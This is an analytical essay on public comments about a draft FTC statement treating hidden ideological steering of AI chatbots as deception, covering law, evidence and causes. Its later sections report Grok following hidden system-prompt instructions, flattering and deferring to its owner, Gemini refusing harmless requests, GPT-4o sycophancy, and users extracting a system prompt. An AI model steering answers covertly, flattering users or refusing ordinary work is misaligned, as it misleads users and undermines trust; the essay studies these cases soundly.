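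8. Say that any later case based on unfairness must meet the separate three-part test that Congress wrote into the statute.

Sayyed also suggests that the Commission gather facts before it finishes the statement. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to hand over information, which would help it learn what they promise and whether the steering it describes takes place.

A statement with all eight changes would only tell companies not to mislead customers about checkable features of a system's design, which is close to what the law already requires. The fifth change would put Chairman Ferguson at odds with the president, whose order requires the statement to address preemption.

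Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, would keep the part of the statement that addresses state burdens on interstate commerce, but they reject the idea that the FTC should police the ideology of AI systems. They share the Commission's worry about state laws and cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. A company can't build fifty versions of one model, so they expect it to design for the strictest large state, which they call the "Sacramento effect". They also want Congress to write a national framework.

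Purnell and Thierer argue that to enforce the draft, officials would have to compare a company's stated ideology with its source code and its system's answers. They ask whether video game makers would also have to declare their politics before a release, since games express social and political values too. They also see a contradiction, because the administration has accused European governments of censoring American platforms and would now supervise those companies' speech itself.

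Purnell and Thierer's position is hard to carry out through this statement. The Commission says a state law must yield because it requires conduct that Section 5 forbids. If Section 5 does not forbid undisclosed ideology in an AI system, as they believe, a state law requiring such ideology doesn't conflict with Section 5. The challenge to state laws would then need another basis, such as a new act of Congress or a lawsuit over interstate commerce.

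Inserra and colleagues hold a similar view. They praise the Commission for recognizing that state AI laws threaten free speech, but warn that "trading many regulators for one" would not help if the one also burdens speech. They say the administration could instead use the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade. They also recommend teaching users how to judge AI answers, much as the FTC already teaches people to recognize fraud. Such lessons could make people more cautious in general, but people still would not know which answers a developer had adjusted.

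### Withdrawing it to protect speech

The groups that object on free-speech grounds disagree about state AI laws and most other political questions, but they all believe the FTC can't decide whether a developer has distorted an answer without first deciding what the right answer is.

The Washington Legal Foundation opposes Colorado's law and wants the federal government to keep fighting such laws in court under the First Amendment. But it asks the Commission to withdraw the draft because it says a "Federal Truth Commission" would be worse. It imagines a future Commission that believes "reality has a socialist bias" and punishes AI systems for dwelling on the benefits of free markets.

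The Washington Legal Foundation also doubts that disclosures would do any good. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that may cause cancer, and so many post the warning that most people ignore it. The foundation expects AI companies to put a disclaimer on everything in the same way. Users would then either stop noticing the disclaimers or believe them and stop using the products, which would defeat the administration's aim of speeding up AI.

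Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that a later Commission could declare that a model's treatment of climate science, vaccine safety or American history suppresses accuracy. They promise to oppose that as well. They want the draft withdrawn because they say it violates the First Amendment, exceeds the Commission's authority over companies and states, and invites "jawboning", which means using official pressure to get private speakers to change what they say. A developer that can't tell what the FTC would allow may give officials the answers they seem to want. The groups would leave the FTC its power over AI companies' billing, data practices, security claims and marketing.

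The ACLU urges the Commission not to adopt the draft, but it would let federal and state agencies regulate AI systems that help decide who gets a job or an apartment. It regards those systems as conduct, and systems that write or answer questions as speech. As an example of proper enforcement, it cites the FTC's July 2026 settlement with RentGrow over inaccurate tenant screening. It also quotes Ferguson's 2025 promise, made in a different dispute, to "leave the legislating to the people's representatives in Congress and in the States".

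In *Comments of Free Press* (2026), written for a media advocacy group, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood ask the Commission to abandon the draft. They see the proposal as part of the administration's wider campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion, and argue that the Commission would single out companies for following longstanding expert advice on correcting bias. They would prefer transparency and audits of AI tools.

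TechFreedom is gentler in tone. Szóka and colleagues commend the FTC for taking public comment before issuing any statement, as TechFreedom had asked it to do in March. They ask the Commission to keep to its established deception principles, which in their view already stop it from policing bias. They argue that the market can deal with slant because users can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. They appeal to conservatives by recalling that in 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have codified the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule on balance in broadcasting.

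### Withdrawing it to protect consumers and civil rights

The civil-rights groups worry more about people whom companies use AI to judge than about people who ask chatbots questions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) filed a comment with eight other organizations, including the Legal Defense Fund, Common Cause and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. They argue that the Commission is addressing a hypothetical harm and ignoring documented ones, such as discriminatory lending and facial recognition that works less well on Black and Asian people and on women. They add that the Commission cites no case in which a company deceived a consumer by complying with a state AI law or civil-rights protections.

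The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and its co-signers give the example of a screening system that approves white applicants for an apartment and rejects Black applicants in a similar position. They say that under the Commission's theory, a company that tried to fix this could be accused of deception. But a system that treats equally qualified tenants alike is also more accurate, and the Commission doesn't object to accuracy. Even so, the groups worry that a company that can't tell which corrections the FTC would object to may make fewer of them.

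The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income clients, signed that comment and also filed its own. It asks the FTC to withdraw the draft and adopt stronger protections for consumers. It points out that lenders already test their models for discrimination and that federal credit law encourages this. It fears the statement would leave lenders unsure how they may lawfully test for bias.

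The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, is mainly concerned with who gets to override the states. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC asks the FTC to rescind the statement and leave preemption to Congress. In July 2025, the Senate rejected Senator Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and that December Republicans dropped another attempt at preemption from the defense bill. EPIC regards the FTC's proposal as a way around those defeats.

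EPIC disagrees with R Street about what the number of state bills shows. It counts about 1,400 AI bills introduced in 2026, but says that more than 80 percent of such bills don't pass and that most cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes or computer science education. The number of bills is therefore weak evidence of a heavy burden. R Street's concern about a few large states could still be justified, because one strict California law can affect the whole market however many bills fail elsewhere.

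The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the draft withdrawn and the Commission's independence restored. By statute, the FTC has five members, no more than three of them from one party. The federation says the public has less reason to trust the agency's independence since commissioners Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya were removed. It wants the FTC to spend its time on AI-assisted scams, fake advertisements and chatbots that pose as therapists or lawyers. The Open Markets Institute's media center also asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. In *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight*, it accuses the Commission of inventing a conflict between federal and state law.

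State officials have the most direct stake in that conflict. On July 31, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia. The states included Colorado, California, New York and Illinois.

Resistance to federal preemption was broader in 2025, when 17 Republican governors and a group of 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders about the proposed moratoriums, according to EPIC. Those letters don't show where the signers stand on the FTC's proposal, because a moratorium would have broadly stopped states from regulating AI, while the Commission claims to displace only laws that would make a company deceive its customers.

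## What consumers expect of AI systems, and whether it can be proved

Commenters who want different things from the FTC often make the same complaint, that it hasn't shown anyone was deceived. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) puts it most bluntly, saying that the Commission has not identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". That describes the draft fairly, but the missing evidence is not yet a legal defect. The FTC only has to show that a practice is likely to mislead, and it doesn't have to prove even that in a policy statement.

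In a lawsuit, the Commission would have to show that people understood a company's advertising as a promise, that they expected a system without hidden aims, and that the difference between what they expected and what they got mattered to them. The Commission has an argument on each point, but not much evidence so far.

### Reading a promise off an advertisement

The leading case on how the FTC finds an unstated promise in an advertisement concerns Kraft Singles cheese slices. In the early 1980s Kraft began losing customers to cheaper imitation slices and responded with advertisements about milk. In one commercial, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark while a mother explains that "Kraft has five ounces per slice", so her daughter's bones get the calcium they need. Kraft did use five ounces of milk to make each slice, but about 30 percent of the calcium was lost in processing, and most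 imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

The Commission found that the commercial implied that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more than most imitation slices. The commissioners reached these findings by watching the commercial and listing the parts that conveyed each claim, without relying on a survey. For the comparison with milk, they pointed to the word "has", the repeated five-ounce figure, the word "so" (which tied the milk to the calcium) and the picture of the filling glass. Kraft had later changed "has" to "is made from" and added small print giving the true figure of 70 percent, but the Commission found the commercial misleading even with these changes.

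Kraft appealed, arguing that commissioners can't know what ordinary viewers read into a commercial, since viewers differ in education and in their experience of the product. It wanted the FTC to produce outside evidence whenever a claim was merely implied. The appeals court enforced the FTC's order in an opinion by Flaum, *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1992).

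As Sayyed explains the decision, however, the FTC may rely on its own reading only where the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of the advertisement. Otherwise it needs extrinsic evidence. He traces that approach from the FTC's 1984 decision in *Thompson Medical*, about a pain-relief cream called Aspercreme, to the 2017 appeals court decision in *ECM BioFilms*, about an additive that supposedly made plastic biodegradable. There, consumer surveys established the implied claim.

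Most of the AI slogans do badly on this test. "Like an expert in your pocket" has nothing like the "so" in Kraft's commercial, which connected the stated fact to the unstated one. The slogan suggests that the product is knowledgeable and handy. It leaves open whether the expert has opinions or works for someone who does, and both are true of most experts. Sayyed classes the line as puffery, along with "Meet your thinking partner" and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion".

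He is more convincing about the pocket expert than about xAI. "Truth-seeking" is too vague to measure as the FTC measured Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy, but it does describe what the product is meant to do, which is what the Commission says companies misdescribe. If a developer trained a chatbot to distort the truth on one subject and then sold it as "truth-seeking," a customer could reasonably call the slogan false.

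The FTC avoided a similar dispute in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". According to Techdirt, Timothy Muris, then the chairman, explained that the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a task the First Amendment leaves to the public. His reason did not depend on whether viewers took the slogan literally, so the decision is weak support for treating "truth-seeking" as puffery.

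The Commission's best reply is that it doesn't have to find the whole promise in a single slogan. Under the 1983 letter, it can consider an entire document, how phrases are placed together and the nature of the transaction. A developer's home page, app store listing and sign-up screen might together convey something that isn't in any one line. The Commission might also get some help on appeal, because courts have traditionally deferred to its findings about what an advertisement conveys. Flaum treated that question as closer to fact than to law.

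That deference may help the FTC less than it seems. Sayyed points out that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts interpret Section 5 for themselves. *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, so the older deference to the agency's factual findings, such as what an advertisement means, may well survive it. But that deference applies only when the commissioners have decided the case themselves in the agency's own proceedings. If the FTC sues in federal court, it has to persuade a trial judge of what the advertisement means.

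### One promise for a whole industry

Another part of the Kraft case is awkward for the draft, because the FTC found different claims in two commercials for the same product in the same campaign. The Commission found that the second commercial, which showed schoolchildren lining up for a class picture, also equated a slice's calcium with that of five ounces of milk. But it declined to find that this commercial claimed superiority over imitation slices, as the first had. The commercial didn't mention those slices or show anything that invited a comparison, and the outside evidence didn't show that it made the claim either.

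That is hard to reconcile with reading the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as making a single promise. The products also differ. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say that a medical-support tool, a hiring screen and an educational chatbot should not behave alike, and that two users of the same system may expect different things from it.

A promise of truth also doesn't always imply a promise of neutrality. Truthly, for example, is a chatbot promoted for its Catholic outlook. It discloses that outlook and disclaims impartiality, yet part of its slogan is "Truthly tells you the truth." Techdirt thinks consumers might struggle to reconcile these statements, in which case the FTC could find the disclosure ineffective and bring a charge over the chatbot's religious answers. This seems too pessimistic, because the FTC's theory concerns answers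 that consumers wouldn't expect, and someone who downloads a Catholic chatbot is unlikely to be surprised by Catholic answers.

News outlets are a similar case. The *New York Times* has promised "All the News That's Fit to Print" since 1897, and Breitbart promises in its editorial guidelines to report the truth "accurately and fairly", but few readers of either would conclude that its editors have no political views.

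The Commission could answer that chatbots differ from newspapers. Readers have had decades to learn which way a newspaper leans, and everyone who buys it sees the same front page. A chatbot answers people privately, one at a time, and they may think of it as a reference book or even a calculator, and so expect no editorial line. In the draft, the Commission relies on the product's purpose as well as companies' claims about it, so it could argue that consumers expect this of the whole industry, whatever slogans companies use.

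This is a reasonable guess about how people think of chatbots, but it hasn't been proved. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* allows the Commission to presume in some circumstances that an omission leaves buyers with a false belief. But the Commission also accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. Sayyed argues that it therefore can't simply presume that users expect none of the objectives it dislikes.

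The Commission gets more help from a footnote to the 1983 letter, which says that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The Commission therefore doesn't have to show that most people hold the expectation. If a quarter of a chatbot's users believed that nobody had trained it to favor a political outcome, that might well be enough, even if the rest were cynical. The FTC would still need evidence that that many users believed it.

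### What the 90 percent figure can show

The 90 percent figure about fact-checking is the only number in the draft that comes close to describing consumers. The Commission cites Ted Ladd's *Forbes* column for it instead of Anthropic's research, and a columnist's secondhand account is a weak source.

A chatbot's developer can also observe only some of the checking that users do. Anthropic can see what people type to Claude, so it can count how often they ask for a source, question a number or tell the model it has made a mistake. It ordinarily can't see a user open another browser tab, call a pharmacist, or try the formula in a spreadsheet and find the total is wrong. To the extent that the figure comes from chat records, it measures only checking inside the chat. The true rate would then be higher, and nobody could tell by how much from the chats alone.

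Sayyed grants that the figure "may establish reliance", but even that may concede too much. Someone who asks when a film came out and doesn't check the answer may not be relying on it for anything. People also skip checking because the stakes are low or checking is a nuisance. Most people accept terms of service without reading them, and it would be odd to infer that they expect the terms to be generous.

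Even if the figure established reliance, it would not establish what users believe about how developers train their systems. Sayyed argues that it fits equally well with users who expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. It would also fit users who assume that a system has some political slant but don't think the slant affects everyday requests, such as those for recipes.

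According to PPC Land, the Commission's defense is that it uses the 90 percent figure to show that undisclosed steering has higher stakes when people take answers largely at face value. That is a fair use, and the argument would hold even if the real number were a good deal lower. But the figure then concerns how much harm a deception could do, so the Commission still needs other evidence that people hold the expectation in the first place.

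### What surveys have asked

The available surveys mostly cover topics other than what consumers expect of AI systems. Pew found that about half of US adults use chatbots, so a deceptive practice at a large developer could reach many people. But usage does not show what people believe about how developers design chatbots.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), by Anna Neumann and colleagues, comes closer to the subject by studying what users think about system prompts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation report that 89 percent of participants supported some level of openness about them. The groups cite this in favor of requiring companies to publish their system prompts. They think such a requirement might be constitutional because the text already exists and a company would not have to characterize its own beliefs.

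The Commission could cite the same result as some evidence of materiality, since people who want to see a system's instructions presumably think the instructions could affect them. The evidence is limited, because "some level" of openness might mean anything from a short summary to the full text. Supporting openness in a survey also takes no effort, so we can't infer from it how many people would read a system prompt, or leave a chatbot because of what they found there.

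The 89 percent who want to see the instructions may even hurt the FTC's case on consumer expectations. They already know, or have just learned from the survey, that somebody writes the instructions. They may still not know that the instructions include a political aim, but it is harder to argue that the public thinks of a chatbot as a machine with no one behind it.

None of these figures shows whether users expect a chatbot to be free of undisclosed political aims, which is what the FTC most needs to know. The three groups fault the Commission for having no survey or complaint data on this point, but they provide none themselves. Their own claim that consumers choose among developers by their advertised differences isn't based on a survey either.

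A survey on this subject would be easy to do badly. If researchers asked people whether they expect an AI system to be accurate, nearly everyone would probably say yes. Many of the same people might also say yes if asked whether tech companies influence what chatbots say about politics. Both answers could be sincere, because people can want accuracy and believe that a company has promised it, yet still suspect that the company skews the system's answers.

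In court, the FTC would rely on the first answer and a developer on the second, since silence doesn't mislead someone who already suspects the truth. The FTC could respond that having a vague suspicion about tech companies is very different from knowing that a particular chatbot changes a certain kind of answer. That response seems right for the hidden adjustment to the list of physicists, but weaker for a chatbot that merely sounds a little more liberal or conservative than its user would like.

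In the announcement, Chairman Ferguson invited businesses and consumers to describe "their experiences and concerns" about what the FTC called the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends. The FTC can find witnesses through these comments, and consumer testimony is a recognized form of extrinsic evidence. But the comments can't show what users in general expect, because most people who respond to such an invitation already have a view.

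### Whether hidden steering matters to buyers

If the FTC proved both the promise and the expectation, it would still have to show that the deception was material. In the Kraft case, it had several grounds for finding this. Calcium is a health matter, and Kraft believed that the comparison with milk persuaded people to buy Singles. The Commission presumed that the comparison with imitation slices was material because Kraft had intended to make it. Sales of Singles also rose with the advertisements, even though imitation slices were much cheaper.

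In the draft, the Commission gives reasons instead of figures. Jindia and colleagues quote two of them. A customer may "pay for a service that does not behave as advertised", or may rely on a technology that "by design, produces worse outputs". They object that the Commission does not indicate how telling a customer about slavery would have either effect.

The first reason is weak because it is true of every false claim, including trivial ones. If it were enough, materiality would not be a separate requirement. The second is stronger, because a system that gives worse answers for the user's purposes works less well, and the law presumes that people care how well a product works. The student who needed a citation ranking and got something else received a worse product, but a customer who asked about the causes of the Civil War and got a paragraph on slavery did not.

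A company may also rebut the presumption, as *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* notes in its account of the 1983 letter. For instance, a developer might show that few subscribers left after newspapers reported how it had adjusted its model. Note 48 of the letter calls for "special caution" with implied claims outside the presumption. Sayyed objects that the Commission has instead extended the presumption to a claim it inferred for a whole industry.

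The Commission would deny having done this, on the grounds that an AI system's objective is one of its central characteristics and the presumption always applies to those. Whether this argument works depends on how the Commission words the implied promise. If the promise is that the system aims at the best possible answer, it is plainly central, but a developer that adjusts one kind of historical list can say that its system almost always does so. If the promise is that the developer doesn't adjust historical lists, the developer has clearly broken it, but it isn't obvious that most buyers care.

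Materiality depends on what people would do about the product if they knew about the hidden steering, not on whether the steering changes their political views. A man who finds out that his research assistant has been quietly lobbying him for two months might fire the assistant even if he hasn't changed his mind about anything. Even a large shift in users' opinions would not prove the FTC's case, because some users might not mind the steering. To find out whether users mind, researchers would have to tell them about it and see how they respond.

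### What the FTC would need in a real case

The FTC would do best to start with one company and the pages its customers saw. If the promise isn't clear from those pages, the usual next step is a copy test, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what it told them. Andrews and Maronick (1995), writing about research for FTC cases, list other kinds of outside evidence, including expert testimony and the common usage of terms, but describe copy tests as having become the primary kind. The Kraft opinion also treats a survey of what consumers thought on reading the advertisement as the most convincing outside evidence.

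For a chatbot, researchers might show half the participants the developer's real home page and the other half the same page without the accuracy claim. They would ask everyone what the page conveyed about how the company shapes the system's answers, starting with open-ended questions and then asking more specific ones. If many more people in the first group believed that the company pursues no hidden aims, the FTC could attribute that belief to the accuracy claim.

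The two groups might also give the same answers. If both expected a system without hidden aims, the expectation would come from the product itself, and the FTC would have to argue that the company misled people by saying nothing. If neither did, the theory would fail for that company, whatever another company's customers believed. The developer could also commission its own survey, and the 1983 letter commits the FTC to carefully consider any such evidence introduced.

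Evidence of materiality could come partly from the company's files. A memo in which marketing staff wrote that users will pay more for "unbiased answers" would be strong evidence, since it would suggest that the company intended the message and expected it to sell subscriptions. Steptoe advises companies to check whether their governance documents identify competing objectives and record decisions about steering. The advice is sensible, but companies that follow it may create more records for the FTC to find.

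Outside the files, the FTC could use a choice experiment, in which people pick between two chatbots at different prices after learning that one of them adjusts certain answers. It could also look at cancellations after a developer's hidden instructions became public. The FTC has put similar effort into proving materiality before. When Novartis challenged the FTC's finding of materiality in a case about advertising for a pain reliever, an appeals court upheld the finding, relying on both sides' experts and numerous consumer and market studies.

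The FTC could begin collecting some of this evidence without suing anyone. In September 2025 it used its Section 6(b) power to order seven companies with consumer chatbots to report on their safety practices, data handling and how they make money, according to PPC Land. That inquiry was about children, but a similar order could ask developers for their advertising research and what they know about users' beliefs.

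Much of this would be unnecessary if a company had said outright that it does not train its chatbot to favor any political view. The promise would be explicit, and express claims are presumed to be material. The FTC would then mainly have to prove what the company had done to the model.

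## Telling deliberate steering from error and ordinary design

Proving what a company did to its model is hard, because the same wrong answer can come from a decision, an accident or a side effect that nobody noticed. The FTC's theory depends on telling these apart, since the Commission targets deliberate steering and leaves hallucinations alone. In its comment, the Cato Institute asks how officials would know that an answer was not a mistake, and whether a company could escape by calling it one. PPC Land points out that the Commission does not define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

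### One wrong list and five possible causes

Suppose the student who asked a chatbot for the ten physicists most cited by their peers in the 1920s gets a list with a woman in third place. In the citation records, she ranks fortieth. The student can check the list and find that it is wrong, but can't tell why.

The simplest cause is a gap in the training text. Perhaps the model learned from hundreds of recent articles about this physicist but almost no citation counts from the period, so it treats her present fame as evidence of citations at the time. The Commission would class this as a hallucination, but such gaps can look deliberate. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from ZwillGen, a law firm that considers the draft unworkable, cites research in which models could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not name Pfeiffer's son, because they had learned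 the fact mainly in one direction. Someone who asked only the second question might suspect the developer of removing Pfeiffer from the training data.

Developers filter training text, mostly to remove spam and duplicates, and a filter might accidentally drop old citation tables because they look like junk. The same omission would be deliberate steering if internal messages showed that staff dropped the tables because they thought the citation counts were unfair to women.

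Someone outside the company can also shape the training text. The *Nature* study that the FDD cited tested this by adding scripted Chinese state news to a model's training data. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that the altered model gave a more favorable answer than an unmodified one nearly 80 percent of the time. A government that publishes such news may well intend this effect, but a developer that collects it from the web with other text does not, so the Commission's theory would not reach the developer.

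The list might also be wrong by chance. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently on different days. Investigators can test for this by asking the same question 200 times. If the physicist comes third in four of the lists, chance is a good explanation. If she comes third in 190, something in the system favors her, though the cause may still be the gap.

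The Commission excludes chance errors too, but ZwillGen argues that their frequency is a design choice. Developers influence how confident a model must be before it answers, and a model that responds "I don't know" more often makes fewer mistakes but answers fewer questions. If internal messages showed that a developer chose more guessing because subscribers dislike hearing "I don't know", the developer would have knowingly made the answers less reliable for a commercial reason. That sounds like the Commission's description of a worse output "in service of another objective", yet each wrong answer would also be a hallucination, which the exclusion for chance errors seems to cover. The draft does not resolve this conflict. The FTC would probably do better to bring an ordinary case about claimed error rates, as it did against Workado.

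Raters' preferences are the hardest cause to classify. During post-training, people compare pairs of lists, and they may prefer lists with a few women on them without checking any citations, which teaches the model the same preference. The developer steered the model if it told raters in its guidelines to choose this way, but if it asked only for accurate and helpful answers, the preference came from the raters themselves. Hiring a more representative group might not prevent this. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quote a 2026 paper by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who expect that even raters from a broad cross-section of society would pass on that society's "prevailing norms, assumptions, and biases".

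The guidelines, a sample of the ratings, and copies of the model from before and after post-training would help show which of these happened. Internal messages might show whether anyone noticed. A developer that discovers the preference, leaves it in place and keeps advertising accuracy is in a worse position than one that never knew. Ordinary deception law does not require intent, so the FTC could sue even a developer that never knew over a false claim about performance. But it would have trouble using the draft's theory against that developer, because the theory requires that somebody pursued an objective.

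A system prompt is much easier to investigate. If it contains the sentence "In lists of scientists, include women and people from colonized countries," investigators have the instruction in writing, and a log of changes may show who added it and when. They can also ask the question 200 times with the sentence and 200 times without it, then compare the answers. PPC Land reads the draft as covering companies that configure a model this way as well as those that train one. On that reading, the company that wrote the prompt, which may have built on someone else's model, would be at risk unless users expected the instruction or knew about it. Intent is harder to establish when the wording is vague, because whoever wrote "be inclusive" may have been thinking about tone and not citation rankings.

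Suppose the student gets no ranking because safety training has made the chatbot refuse to compare people. The Commission's exceptions for unprotected speech and cybersecurity do not cover a question about physicists, but the student can see the refusal and is unlikely to be misled. The developer's written refusal policy and its tests for excessive caution would show whether the developer intended the chatbot to refuse harmless questions.

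Giving users a hidden substitute instead of a refusal is more of a problem. The Cato Institute says the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, and that Anthropic then released it again with filters that send questions on certain dangerous topics to less capable models. Cato argues that this would appear deceptive under the draft. The cybersecurity exception might protect part of this. Whether the rest misled anyone would depend on what Anthropic told users about the switch.

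### Whether steering needs a baseline

Critics say the Commission misunderstands where a model's answers come from. ZwillGen argues that models are not truthful by default, and that engineers work toward accuracy using the same training and prompts that the Commission regards with suspicion. Public Knowledge and its co-signers add that, in the strict technical sense, an accurate language model matches the patterns of the text it learned from, whether or not that text is true. They compare a model to a search engine, where a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong but nobody can say whether the ranking method as a whole is "accurate".

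They are right about the engineering, so the FTC can't prove suppression by putting the student's question to an unaltered model and comparing the responses. A model that has only been pre-trained might write more questions instead of answering.

But the FTC doesn't need a completely unaltered model to show that somebody made a particular change and hid it. Investigators can compare the model that a company sold with the same model minus one instruction or one round of training, then check whether the difference matches what the company told its customers. Sayyed shares many of the critics' doubts, but he accepts the part of the theory that concerns this kind of mismatch.

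This reply works best when investigators can isolate the change. It works badly for a slant produced by thousands of small decisions together, because there is no single decision to remove and perhaps nobody ever chose the result. It also doesn't fix the problem with the Commission's phrase about a "worse output", which needs some standard of better and worse. The Commission's position would be stronger if it asked only what objective the company had pursued and concealed.

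Concealment is hard to show when a developer publishes its aims. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instill "good judgment" and "ethical character", according to the Washington Free Beacon article *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026). The FTC might not accept the document as adequate disclosure, since few customers will read 84 pages, but it would struggle to call training on those published principles surreptitious.

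### What "accuracy" means for different questions

The Commission put accuracy in the title of its draft but did not clearly define the term. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that "truthfulness", "objectivity" and "best output" are not clearly defined either. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, writes that accuracy might mean that a model faithfully reflects its training data, even if the data are skewed. Or it might mean that the data themselves should reflect the world.

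Whether a change to a model suppresses accuracy can depend on whether accuracy means fidelity to the original training data or to the world. Suppose the student's chatbot learned mostly from English texts and leaves out several Germans who belong in the top ten. Adding German journals to the training data would be tampering under the first reading and a repair under the second. Most people, and presumably the Commission, would call it a repair. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which learned mainly from white men's faces and did worse on other people. Developers made them more accurate by correcting the bias.

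Fidelity to the world is a usable standard only for questions that facts can settle, as citation counts can settle the student's question. ZwillGen also asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All of them named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. No record can show whether Einstein or Ford belongs on the list, so if a developer had steered the answer, nobody could prove it from the names.

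Sayyed would limit the Commission to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it identified or avoided specified data. This would keep officials from judging opinions, but it need not exclude whole subjects from enforcement. For example, a company might sell a marriage-advice chatbot as neutral and secretly instruct it to talk users out of divorce. Anyone who read the instruction could see that the claim of neutrality was false, even though nobody can say what advice would be correct for a particular couple. The FTC should not infer such an instruction merely from advice that seems to favor marriage too strongly.

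An answer about contested history usually states facts and emphasizes some of them over others. The FTC would find it much easier to charge a developer that trained its chatbot to misstate a war's death toll than one that trained it to discuss one cause of the war before another. In creative work, the user decides what the chatbot should write, and a story about dragons doesn't deceive anyone. The FTC might still object to a hidden aim that the user never asked for, such as advertising a brand of cereal in a bedtime story.

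Flattery further complicates the distinction because models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and people often prefer agreement. The Cato Institute notes that OpenAI reworked its GPT-4o model after finding it "overly flattering or agreeable". ZwillGen asks whether a developer that trains a model to resist a user's bias has overridden the user's objective or prevented an inaccuracy. The answer seems clear for the student's question, since a person who asks for citation counts wants the real ones, but it is less clear for someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan and hopes for encouragement.

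### Grok and Gemini

xAI's chatbot Grok provides several of the best-known cases. In February 2025, users who got Grok to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. This is closer to the Commission's theory than the evidence in the draft. The company promoted Grok as a seeker of truth, while a hidden instruction told it to disregard part of the evidence on a question that was at least partly factual.

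On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on X about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever wrote that instruction meant to steer the answers. If it was an employee, xAI might still be liable even if the employee had broken its rules. The FTC might find it harder to show that the replies were likely to mislead, because they were so out of place that users noticed at once. A subtler instruction could have lasted much longer. After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which made later changes easier to trace.

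In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologized and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The update included instructions for Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines "undesirably steered" Grok into ignoring its core values to keep replies engaging. It also called the code deprecated, so staff may have written the lines deliberately without meaning to use them again. An instruction to be engaging could have led Grok to praise Hitler without anyone at xAI wanting that result. The Commission does not explain how to treat a case like this, where a design choice caused a malfunction.

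xAI's repair also fits oddly into the draft. According to Inside Privacy, the Commission's examples of conduct that could raise concerns include changing outputs in response to political or public pressure. xAI changed Grok's instructions under a great deal of public pressure. It presumably has little to fear, because users don't expect a chatbot to praise Hitler and the company announced the fix.

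In November 2025, Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other flattering comparisons. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users. To test that explanation, researchers could repeat the questions in neutral words and replace Musk's name with another executive's. If Grok still favored Musk, the prompts would not be the whole cause, but researchers would need xAI's records to learn whether anyone had asked for the favoritism.

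A model could come to favor its owner without anyone requesting it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a contested subject. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk might have said. If that is right, Grok deferred to its owner without being told to.

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after its image generator had produced racially diverse Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the model had become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

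Google pursued an objective on purpose and got results it did not want. The tuning contradicted no fact when a user asked for "a doctor", and many users may have welcomed it, but it produced a false picture when a user asked for a German soldier in 1943. The Commission would have to decide whether choosing the objective is enough or whether Google must also have intended the falsehood. Since the draft is about the objectives of AI systems, choosing the objective would probably be enough, although users could hardly have overlooked the result.

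In each of these cases, the best evidence of the cause came from the company's explanation or from instructions that users managed to see.

### The source of "historical injustices"

The Commission's example of a developer correcting "historical injustices" has a weaker basis. It comes from an April 2026 Fox News article, *Anthropic's moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices*. The suggestion in its headline was a sentence in a 2023 research paper by Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, about an experiment on admission to a law school class.

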